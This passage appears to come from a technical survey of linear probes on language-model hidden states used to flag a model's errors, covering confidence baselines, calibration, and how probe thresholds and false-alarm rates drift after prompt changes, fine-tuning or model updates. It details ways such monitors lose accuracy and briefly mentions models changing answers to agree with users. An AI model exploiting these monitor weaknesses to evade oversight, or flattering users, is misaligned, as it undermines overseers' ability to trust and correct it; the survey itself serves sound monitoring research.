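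In a follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found the same pattern in three models and 24 datasets, including some on gender and general language tasks. The weighted measure accounted for at least 93% of the variation, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%. The authors also proved that the relation is almost a straight line because AUROC and the similarity level off in nearly the same way as s grows. The proof assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers and bell-shaped score distributions. In simulations with very unequal numbers, the relation was looser.

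The relation follows largely from the mathematics and restates in geometric terms how well a probe transfers, so it doesn't favour any of the three views. It also can't be used to predict transfer to an ungraded task, because computing it requires a probe trained on that task's grades.

An ordinary cosine near zero is weak evidence that a model encodes errors differently across tasks. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found low cosines, with a maximum of 0.31, between the directions for science questions, school biology and popular misconceptions in five models. In the smaller Qwen model, the cosine between science and biology was below 0.16 in absolute value. Yet choosing biology answers with the science direction was correct 20 percentage points more often than choosing them by the model's output probabilities, while the direction fitted on biology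 brought no improvement.

The biology direction may have been inaccurate, because it came from only 10 to 30 questions. Random error makes estimated directions less similar even when the true ones are the same. A simple control is to train two probes on separate halves of one dataset and measure their similarity. If that similarity is only 0.3, then a similarity of 0.3 between probes from two tasks is not evidence that the true directions differ.

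### What would decide between the three views

The three views make different predictions for two experiments.

| Experiment | One shared direction | Separate signals | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on many task families, test on an unseen one | Nearly as good as the unseen family's own probe | No better than output probabilities | In between, and better for related families |
| Remove the directions shared by other families, then train on the unseen one | Falls to chance | Hardly changes | Falls part of the way |

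For true and false statements, the results of Ying and colleagues count against both a single shared encoding and entirely separate ones, unless the specific directions they found are mostly shortcuts. For errors in a model's own answers, the evidence is closer to separate signals. Probes trained on other task families did poorly in the experiments of Azizian and colleagues and performed at chance in those of Jafar and colleagues. The main evidence for a shared signal comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas, whose probes transferred between reasoning tasks better than chance, but this may reflect progress through the reasoning instead of errors. If a general error signal exists, it has so far been too weak for a probe trained on recalling facts to work on reading a passage.

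A decisive version of the first experiment would have to change only the skill, which most published comparisons do not do. Researchers could ask a model the same questions once from memory and once with a passage that contains the answer, and grade both sets by the same rule. HotpotQA, which Orgad and colleagues used both with and without its passages, is suited to this. The probes for the two conditions should be trained on the same number of examples, and the test sets should have the same share of wrong answers. If probes still failed to transfer between the two conditions, but did transfer between different topics within each, the difference in skill would be the most likely cause.

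## Whether a probe adds anything to the model's own confidence

A probe that works on a new task may be detecting only that the model is unsure or that the question is hard. An overseer can often learn both without reading hidden states. The probabilities the model assigns to its tokens can indicate how unsure it is, and disagreement among other models suggests that a question is hard. Orgad and colleagues found that transferred probes rarely beat a baseline built from the model's output scores.

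Researchers use four main confidence baselines. The simplest is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. For P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct and records the probability of "True". For semantic entropy, the researcher samples ten or more answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings vary. The first two require almost no extra computation, P(True) requires one more pass through the model, and semantic entropy requires many more.

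### Comparing both on the same answers

The most direct test scores the same answers with the probe and with the model's output confidence. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output confidence had the higher AUROC in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters, by as much as 0.157, even though the study chose the best layer and the best of five token positions for the probe. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could give a score before the model wrote anything.

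A probe that scores lower than the baseline can still be useful if it catches errors the baseline misses. To test this, researchers compare a predictor fit on the baseline signals with one fit on the same signals plus the hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions and for a task whose label depended on whether an identifier existed in a database. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used a text-only baseline, and *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicted whether misleading shortcuts influence a model on physics problems.

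| What the predictor detects | Gain in AUROC from hidden states |
|---|---|
| Errors about identifiers | 0.002 and 0.004 (two models) |
| Multiple-choice errors | 0.029 and 0.060 (two models) |
| Failures in reasoning | 0.037 and 0.041 (two model sizes) |
| Sensitivity to physics shortcuts | 0.067 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.137) |

Adding hidden states to the output baseline usually improved error detection, but only by a few hundredths of AUROC. A probe that scores well on its own may still add little. Hidden states alone detected errors better on the identifier task than on multiple choice, but adding them helped less on the identifier task because the output baseline was already close to perfect.

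Claims that a model "knows more than it says" often rest on comparing a probe with the model's written answers, which are a weaker baseline than its output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show how much the choice of baseline matters. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. A linear probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, reached an AUROC of 0.964.

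The model chooses between the two words by their raw output scores:

m = score(YES) − score(NO)

The small model answers YES when m is above zero. Here m was always above zero, so the model always answered YES, but m was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. Using the hidden states raised the AUROC by only 0.076, and by 0.008 in the eight-billion-parameter version. Raising the threshold for YES increased the small model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without any probe.

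Villuri and colleagues compare the probe with m to separate three situations in which a model's answers are no better than guessing. If m ranks the answers well, a better threshold is enough. If m is at chance but the probe is not, the overseer needs the hidden states. If both are at chance, there is no signal for a linear probe to find.

In a second task, the models had to find where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On long paths, which the models couldn't follow, m scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58. On short paths, which they could partly follow, m scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. In this experiment, the probe helped most on problems the models had partly worked out.

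These tasks have two fixed possible answers. When models wrote their own answers instead, a baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the hidden-state probes on new datasets.

### Removing confidence by partial correlation

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together once a third has been accounted for. Let a be the correlation between a probe's score and the errors, b the correlation between the probe's score and low confidence, and c the correlation between low confidence and the errors. The partial correlation between the probe and the errors is

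(a − b·c) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Suppose the probe and low confidence each correlate at 0.6 with the errors and at 0.8 with each other. The probe's partial correlation with the errors, controlling for confidence, is then (0.6 − 0.48) / 0.48, or 0.25, so more than half of the probe's apparent signal was already available from confidence.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied this method to 14 models reading Wikipedia text. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Carmichael replaced all values with their ranks and controlled for the highest probability the model gave to any next token and for the overall size of the hidden state. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, these controls reduced the probe's correlation with loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across the 14 models,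 they removed between 44% and 76% of the correlation, with an average of 60.3%.

Stronger controls reduced the GPT-2 figure further, to 0.211 with entropy added and to 0.140 with a small neural network trained on the model's final layer added instead. Partial correlation can remove only what the chosen measure of confidence captures, so a crude measure makes the probe look more independent of the model's confidence than it is.

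The remaining signal varied a lot between models, from only about 0.09 in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B to 0.21–0.28 in Qwen 2.5 models of every size tested. The low Llama 3.2 3B result is surprising because that model had the error probes that transferred best in Kazei's comparison. The two results would be consistent if the transferable part of Llama's signal were mostly confidence or a tendency to refuse. But predicting token loss is also different from predicting a wrong answer, and no one has applied both tests to the same probes.

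Even a clear partial correlation may have little practical value. Carmichael let the probe and a confidence monitor each flag 20% of the tokens, and counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median. On GPT-2, the errors that the probe flagged and the confidence monitor missed made up 14.9% of all errors. A monitor that flagged tokens at random would have added 13.0%. On Llama 3.1 8B, where the probe had almost no independent signal, the share was still 12.0%. The share of extra errors caught is therefore meaningful only when compared with the share that random flagging would catch.

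### Scoring only the confident answers

An overseer who already reviews uncertain answers needs a probe mainly for the confident ones. Gorbett and colleagues asked models whether claims were true and kept the half of each model's answers in which it was most confident. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, 39% of these confident answers were wrong, and the probes beat the model's confidence by a median of 0.18 or 0.30 AUROC, depending on the type of probe. On the other datasets, where 17% to 26% of confident answers were wrong, the probes improved little on the model's confidence.

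*The Confidence Manifold* found the same contrast across all answers. On TruthfulQA, output-based methods scored 0.44 to 0.64 and probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, and a method based on hidden states scored 0.91 to 0.97. A model that has learned a misconception gives the wrong answer a high probability.

A probe's advantage also depends on how researchers compute the baseline. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction in the hidden states picked the right answer to science questions up to 32 percentage points more often than output probabilities did. Their baseline scored each option by the probability the model assigned to its text, and Qwen-2.5-7B was right only 48% of the time by that measure. Showing the model all the options and having it choose a letter might give a stronger baseline and a smaller gain.

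Testing only confident answers puts the confidence baseline at a disadvantage, because its values are then too close together to rank the answers well. A probe that measures the same uncertainty with different random errors would be less affected, so it could outperform confidence without measuring anything new. To check for this, researchers could also select the answers that the probe rates least likely to be wrong and test whether confidence still finds errors among them.

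*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions about financial reports and counted an answer as confident if the model gave it eight times out of eight. Output signals fell towards chance on these answers. Probes read before the answer scored 0.70 to 0.73 on one dataset, FinQA. On the other, TAT-QA, only 44 to 74 of the confident answers were wrong, too few to establish that the probes did better.

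### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors on more data. They drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong, and called the error consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. In the Qwen and Llama families, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the errors an overseer has to catch.

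The table gives average AUROC over four models and two datasets, SciQ (school science) and TriviaQA. A transferred probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, transferred | 0.89 | 0.75 |
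| Transferred probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on consistent errors, because the study selected them for having answers that never vary. The probes also lost accuracy, but they remained clearly more accurate than every output-based method, even after transfer. Part of this advantage may come from their training data, which contained only consistent errors. An ordinary probe trained on a mixture of errors might do worse. Orgad and colleagues' probes also performed worst on questions where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

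Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer a reason for these limits. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. In their experiments, one class of false answers had hidden states that largely overlapped with those of correct answers, and standard detectors failed on it. Another class formed separate clusters and was easy to detect. This fits the birth-year results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose probe gave low error scores to wrong but close birth years for people the model seemed to know.

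### Errors planted in a chain of reasoning

The largest reported advantage of probes over confidence comes from Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They built 500 multi-turn arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one. A linear probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants, and it also recognised kinds of error missing from its training data. No output signal they report, such as entropy or token probability, exceeded 0.70. When asked how confident they were, the models gave answers at the top or bottom of the scale, and the error rate was about the same at both ends.

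This shows that hidden states can contain a strong signal about a planted error that output confidence lacks. But among conversations with a planted error, the same probe was close to chance at predicting which would end in a wrong final answer. An overseer could use the probe to learn that an earlier step is wrong, but not whether the model will recover. A probe trained on the final result might predict that better.

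The comparison also favours the probe somewhat, because the probe learned from labeled examples while each output signal was a single untrained number. A second model that checked the arithmetic would be a stronger baseline.

Goel and colleagues then used the probe to choose between several continuations, keeping the one the probe scored as least likely to be an error. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong results and made no correct ones wrong. The result is promising, but it rests on very few cases.

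### Whether the signal belongs to the model

If a probe detects only how hard a question is, it should be possible to predict a model's errors without its hidden states. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used the average failure rate of five other models on an item to predict whether a sixth would fail. This reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the sixth model's hidden states. The study concludes that the probe mostly detects difficulty that all the models share. An overseer can't always use this baseline, because computing the failure rates requires the correct answers, but it helps explain what a probe has learned.

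Differences in difficulty between broad categories of questions can also explain most of a probe's score. Kazei sorted questions into three groups, which the model answered correctly 62%, 33% and 20% of the time. A predictor given the group and some features of the prompt came within 2.4 percentage points of the hidden-state probe, a gap smaller than the variation between test runs.

Comparing several attempts at the same problem completely removes the effect of difficulty. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does this with diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. For each problem that a model solved on some attempts but not others, the researchers measured how often the probe ranked a successful attempt above a failed one, then averaged the results across problems. A probe that detects only a problem's difficulty gets 0.5 on this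 measure, as does any pre-answer probe, because both give every attempt at a problem the same score.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a target model answered a question, whether it would be correct. The probes used either the target's own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with a model that only converts text into vectors. On the full test sets, the target's own probe was slightly better than the best probe trained on another model for Gemma on factual questions. It had no advantage for Llama or Qwen, or for any of the three in mathematics.

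The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a correct prediction for one model was usually correct for another. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes, without retraining them, on only the questions where the two models' results differed. On factual questions, the target's own probe now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. In mathematics, the difference ranged from −0.060 to 0.012, which is no evidence of an advantage.

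The factual advantage is statistically significant but small. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5%, meaning that the model's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. Their figures imply that the best outside probes scored about 0.48 to 0.56 on these questions, so the model's own probes scored roughly 0.50 to 0.57. These are averages over layers, and the best layer would do better. Still, probes retain very little of their accuracy where difficulty is no longer much help.

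The size of the advantage is also hard to interpret. An outside probe may have learned to detect when its own model knows the answer, and on these questions that is exactly when the target is wrong. This would lower the outside probe's score and widen the gap. Ashuach and colleagues found that the factual advantage appears in the early to middle layers and grows towards the later ones, which is consistent with the probe detecting the model retrieving a fact from memory.

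Predictors that read the finished answer don't seem to need the model's own hidden states either. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained whole language models to predict which questions a model would get right. Given only the question, Llama3.1-8B predicted its own results with 69.35% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B predicted Llama's results with 69.0% accuracy. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers.

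They then trained a single predictor on the graded answers of eight models. On average, it beat eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's answers, by 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. Identifying the model that wrote each answer made no meaningful difference, but the phrasing of the answer did. Such a predictor needs far more computation than a linear probe.

### Where a probe earns its place

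A probe is most clearly useful before the model answers, when there is no output confidence yet. At that stage, an overseer without access to the model's internals could run the question through an open model and train a probe on the open model's hidden states instead. The results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this would work as well as probing the answering model in mathematics, and nearly as well on factual questions.

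Once the model has answered, an overseer should start with its output probabilities and correct the threshold applied to them. A probe is worth adding if it improves a predictor that already uses those probabilities, and the test should include tasks the probe wasn't trained on. A probe can also replace semantic entropy when sampling many answers to every question would take too long.

A probe could add most when the model is confidently wrong, but the largest gains on such errors come from probes trained on the same kind of error. Armstrong and colleagues found that, in three models, selecting answers with a direction fitted on TruthfulQA itself raised accuracy by 38 to 45 percentage points over output probabilities. With a direction fitted on science questions, the gain was 5 to 13 points. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models both accept, and its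 AUROC fell from 0.82 within a dataset to between 0.64 and 0.66 on unseen datasets. The transferred probes in *Too Consistent to Detect* did better, averaging 0.75 on consistent errors against 0.66 for P(True), but they were transferred only between two sets of short factual questions.

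## Changes in error rate, prompt and model version after deployment

An overseer's threshold for flagging answers can stop working even if the probe still ranks the answers as well as before. The simplest cause is a change in the error rate.

### The same probe at two error rates

Suppose a probe catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 20% of right ones. The table shows what happens with 1,000 answers.

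| Error rate | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flags that are correct | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 63% | 10% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 17% | 1% |

The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

precision = t·r / (t·r + f·(1 − r))

where r is the error rate, t the share of wrong answers flagged and f the share of right answers flagged. The probe and its AUROC are the same in both rows, but at the lower error rate a reviewer finds almost five false alarms for every real error. To get back to 63% while still catching 80% of errors, the probe could flag only 2.5% of right answers. In the medical collections of Jafar and colleagues, where error rates ran from 6.2% to 71.5%, its precision would range from 21% to 91%. Precision also falls when developers improve the model, because a better model makes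 fewer errors.

If only the error rate changes, and right and wrong answers keep their old score distributions, an overseer can correct the predicted probabilities without refitting the probe. The odds of an error, p/(1 − p), change in proportion to the overall odds:

new odds = old odds × [r′/(1 − r′)] / [r/(1 − r)]

An answer with an error probability of 0.5 when 30% of answers are wrong has an error probability of 0.11 when 5% are wrong. The overseer has to know the new error rate, r′, and usually has to grade a random sample of answers to estimate it.

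Some methods are designed to guarantee a minimum precision. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for probes that predict when a robot will fail. Its procedure searches for a threshold that meets set targets for false alarms and early detection, and leaves the threshold unset if none qualifies. For most targets, it found no qualifying threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs. The guarantee requires new data to come from the same source as the calibration data, so it doesn't cover tasks the robot has not seen.

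### Repairing badly calibrated scores

A probe can be badly calibrated even if the error rate never changes. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, half of the answers were wrong in both the training and test data, but the average expected calibration error was 0.341. A well-calibrated predictor is usually expected to stay below 0.05. One likely reason is that each probe had far more weights than training examples, of which there were 800, so it could fit the examples almost perfectly, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1.

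Platt scaling corrects this by stretching or shrinking the probe's total, z = w·h + b, and shifting it:

p = σ(a·z + c)

The researcher fits a and c on graded answers that the probe was not trained on. If the totals are four times too large, a = 0.25 reduces a total of 4 to 1, and the predicted probability falls from 0.98 to 0.73.

Isotonic regression sorts graded answers by score and merges neighbours whenever a lower score goes with a higher error frequency, without assuming a particular curve. Suppose five answers, from the lowest score to the highest, are right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. The method merges the second and third answers and assigns error probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With so few answers, it overfits. Based on only two examples, it assigns an error probability of 1 to every future answer that scores at least as high as the fourth.

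Mishra and colleagues compared both methods on their four writing styles. The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over four models.

| Writing style | Raw scores | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook prose | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient's plain language | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical notes | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Internet slang | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |

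Platt scaling removed more than half of the calibration error. Mishra and colleagues think isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had an error below 0.05 after Platt scaling, but that threshold may be too strict. Each test used only about 100 answers in ten bins, so even a perfectly calibrated probe could show an error of about 0.1 by chance.

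Neither method can correct a wrong ranking. For one question about p-values, a probe estimated the probability of being correct as 1.000 for the wrong answer and 0.003 for the right one. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which reduced the overconfidence but still ranked the wrong answer higher.

The best threshold also varied with the writing style. For Llama-3-8B it was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' language, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on slang. Most scores lay close to 0 or 1, so keeping the threshold at 0.5 lowered the accuracy of Llama's probe by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, and no model's probe lost more than 9. But the flags could still be useless at that threshold. The reported figures imply that Gemma-3-4B's probe flagged 96 of 100 wrong answers written as clinical notes and 89 of 100 right ones.

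*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in a probe that detects whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe's calibration error was 0.10 to 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Accuracy on that benchmark was 14% with the old threshold and 87% with a new one. This improvement is weak evidence that the probe still ranked cases correctly, because if the old threshold put nearly every case on the same side, always giving the opposite verdict would have been right about 86% of the time.

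Choosing the new threshold required labeled examples from the benchmark. One common way to estimate a new base rate without labels starts from how often the probe's score exceeds the threshold, so it doesn't work when the threshold is wrong. Choosing a new threshold with the labels helped only when the base rate had changed, and otherwise made accuracy slightly worse.

### Prompt wording and reasoning effort

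A new prompt or model version can shift every hidden state. If each one moves by the same vector d, every probe score changes by w·d, where w is the probe's weight vector. The order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same, but some answers cross the threshold. If the scores of right answers follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them, a shift of one standard deviation toward the threshold raises this to about 9%. Thresholds for medical image classifiers have failed at new hospitals for similar reasons, since a new scanner can shift every image it produces.

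Changing the prompt can also alter the direction that separates true statements from false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements about cities and arithmetic, then tested the same probes with "Is the following correct?" before each statement. On arithmetic, the probes lost much of their accuracy in the layers where they had first become accurate, but lost less in later layers. On the simplest facts, the added question affected only a few layers.

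Prompts that asked for a judgement in different words produced similar probe directions, so asking for a judgement at all seems to matter more than the exact wording. These were truth probes. Error probes are usually applied to prompts that already ask for an answer, so rewording the instructions may reduce their performance less. For instance, Jayabahu's unchanged probe still scored at least 0.875 with 14 system prompts.

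More reasoning can make errors harder to predict in advance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. Before the model answered a mathematics problem, the paper's probes predicted whether its most common answer in five attempts would be correct. The table compares the probes' AUROC with that of a predictor based on the words of the question.

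| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Question's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The researchers trained new probes for each level, so the linear probe's decline is not a transfer failure that retraining would fix. They interpret the nonlinear probe's 0.76 as a sign that the hidden states still contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

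Other results make this less certain. The nonlinear probe had no advantage at medium effort, and on programming problems it did worse than the linear probe at every effort level. When the probes were used to predict the share of attempts that would succeed, the nonlinear probe's correlation with the true share fell from 0.44 at low effort to 0.11 at high effort, while the linear probe's fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

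The predictor based on the question's words also lost 0.10, so the errors that remain at high effort may be harder to predict from the question by any method. A probe reading taken after the model has reasoned might do better. Higher effort also cut the error rate from 13.4% to 8.0%. Even if a probe still caught 80% of errors and flagged 20% of correct answers, its precision would fall from 38% to 26%.

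### Numerical differences between runs

Two runs of the same model on the same text can produce slightly different hidden states. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. That order can depend on the batch size, which is how many inputs the hardware processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on 768 probes for sentiment and spam in three models. At the last token of the prompt, changing the batch size or the number format changed only 0.076% of the probes' classifications.

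Rounding differences can change which token a model picks next, and two runs on the same prompt then produce different text. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size changed the text within the first twenty tokens in 25% of cases. Where the texts had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where they had not. Verdicts changed equally often in both directions, and AUROC changed by at most 0.0005.

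Running a model again may produce a different answer, so a change in an error probe's result may be correct. An overseer who reruns the model to check a flag may therefore be scoring a different answer from the one the user saw. Storing the hidden states from the original run, or feeding the original text back into the model, avoids this problem.

Gemma-3-4B's hidden states exceeded the largest number the float16 format can hold, so most of the stored values were unusable.

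### Updates to the model

Developers often update a deployed model without retraining the probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, applied twelve kinds of update to two open models and tested the original probes for harmful requests, personal information and similar targets. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model was already quantized. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had changed how the models represented the information without removing it.

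Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updating a model can change a probe's false-alarm rate even when the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then used the same probes on a later public version of the model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, but AUROC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058.

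The false-alarm rate rose most between the base version of Mistral-7B and its assistant version, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The only large drop in the share of harmful prompts caught was from 74% to 37%, between the first and second versions of the Mistral assistant. Changing only the type of graphics processor left the false-alarm rate within 0.3% of its old value.

Nine of the ten increases occurred in the ten comparisons that started from a base model. Four later training steps on models that were already assistants changed the false-alarm rate by less than a quarter. One of the nine increases was almost sixfold, but in that comparison the input also changed from plain text to a chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Either the template or the new weights could have caused that increase.

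Where the probe reads also matters. With the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1, false alarms more than doubled when the probe averaged over the user's message but fell by more than half when it read the end of the template. However, the probe's layer and settings could also differ between these two tests.

Fine-tuning reduced AUROC much more in Duan's study than in Shire and Kim's, where the losses were small. The reading position might help explain the difference, since Duan read the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes on the tokens of a text transferred between base and assistant models with little loss, but at the last position, where the model forms its answer, even newly trained probes did worse after assistant training in four of six model families. However, Duan found losses at least as large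 with probes that read the response, so position is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that probes trained on base models can rank inputs well in models derived from those base models. Shire and Kim reported that these probes raised more false alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful.

Shire and Kim corrected their thresholds without new labels by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold to flag 1% of them. This brought the average false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts to within 2% of the target. The method doesn't restore the old detection rate, and it works only if the stored prompts resemble those in use.

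An error probe needs more work after a model update because its labels depend on the model. A harmless prompt stays harmless, but the updated model may get a question wrong that the old one got right. The overseer has to run the updated model on the stored questions and grade its answers. Shire and Kim cite a study of error probes for models that process images and text, in which further training mostly shifted all scores by the same amount. That study also shows that no correction based only on ungraded scores can work for every update.

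A probe can also understate how much worse a model has become. The probes in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) predict a model's success on benchmark questions. A probe trained early in the model's training had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76 at later stages. When the researchers added random noise to the model's weights, its benchmark score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the predicted score fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75. An overseer who used the probe's average score to track the error rate would have missed most of the decline.

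### Moving a probe to a different model

Different models can have hidden states of different lengths, and even at the same length the entries don't correspond. Ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between a Llama and a Mistral model with hidden states of equal length (Bakker and Louizos, 2026, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*).

Their alternative, relative representations, describes each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples called anchors. Both models process the same anchors. For a new input, the researchers compute one angle per anchor:

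rᵢ = arccos( g·aᵢ / (|g| |aᵢ|) )

Here g is one long list of the input's hidden states from all layers, and aᵢ is the same list for anchor i. A small angle means that the model represents the input and that anchor similarly. With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 numbers in the same order, so a probe trained on one model's angles can take another model's angles as input.

On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance. Most of the tasks did not involve a model's own errors, but one was to predict from the first 128 tokens of a mathematical solution whether it would be correct. The first three rows of the table average over four models.

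| Probe for mathematical errors | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, trained on the same model | 0.78 |
| Relative representations, trained on the same model | 0.82 |
| Relative representations, moved from another model | 0.78 |
| Relative representations, moved to GPT-OSS-20B | 0.52 |

The method can therefore replace a probe trained on the new model in some cases, but it failed almost completely on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model scored about 0.79, so its internal states did contain information about errors. Relative representations also helped when the model stayed the same. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems (MATH) and tested on another (GSM8K) scored 0.75 with relative representations and 0.63 without.

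A simpler method works better on other tasks. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 unlabeled sentences through two models and looked for the rotation R that best maps one model's hidden states, aᵢ, onto the other's, bᵢ:

minimise Σ |R·aᵢ − bᵢ|²

Rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives a probe for the new model. Across 30 pairs of models, this method beat relative representations by 0.11 AUROC with logistic probes and by 0.19 with probes that use only the difference between the two groups' averages.

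Maps more flexible than a rotation matched the sentences' hidden states more closely but produced worse probes, even with 20,000 sentences. A flexible map fits best by reproducing the directions in which hidden states vary most and shrinking the rest. This distorts any probe that relies on the shrunken directions, whereas a rotation preserves lengths and angles. A close match on the sentences is therefore not evidence that the probe will work.

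Both methods are less suited to error probes than their average results suggest. Alpman and Altun also tried to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. Logistic probes trained on the model itself scored 0.82, while those transferred from another model scored 0.62. The score dropped partly because the two models gave in to the user on different prompts. Transferred error probes have the same problem, because they learned which questions the old model gets wrong, and the new model may get different ones wrong.

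Moving a probe makes sense mainly when no labeled data are available. In four tasks, a moved probe was only as good as a new one trained on 4 to 57 labeled examples. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining if the original labeled texts still exist.

### Recalibrating or retraining

An overseer can decide how to fix the probe by grading a sample of answers from the new conditions and measuring the probe's AUROC on them. If the AUROC has not fallen, a new threshold and Platt scaling are enough. If it has fallen, the next step is to train a new probe on graded answers. If the new probe is no better, the remaining options are to read the model's activations at a different position or to use a different kind of monitor.

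| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Error rate | Reset the threshold and correct the probabilities |
| Batch size or number format | Usually nothing, but score the original text |
| Quantization | Check the threshold, and retrain only if AUROC has fallen |
| Writing style or prompt wording | Recalibrate, and retrain if the prompt now asks for a different kind of judgement |
| Reasoning effort | Retrain, and take the reading after the reasoning |
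| Fine-tuning or a new version | Grade new answers and recalibrate, and retrain if AUROC has fallen |
| A different model | Retrain, or map the old probe if there are no grades |

An old probe mapped onto an updated model still needs to be recalibrated. Duan mapped the new model's hidden states back onto the old model's. Judged by AUROC, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. But when Shire and Kim used a flexible map of this kind, the false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every comparison.

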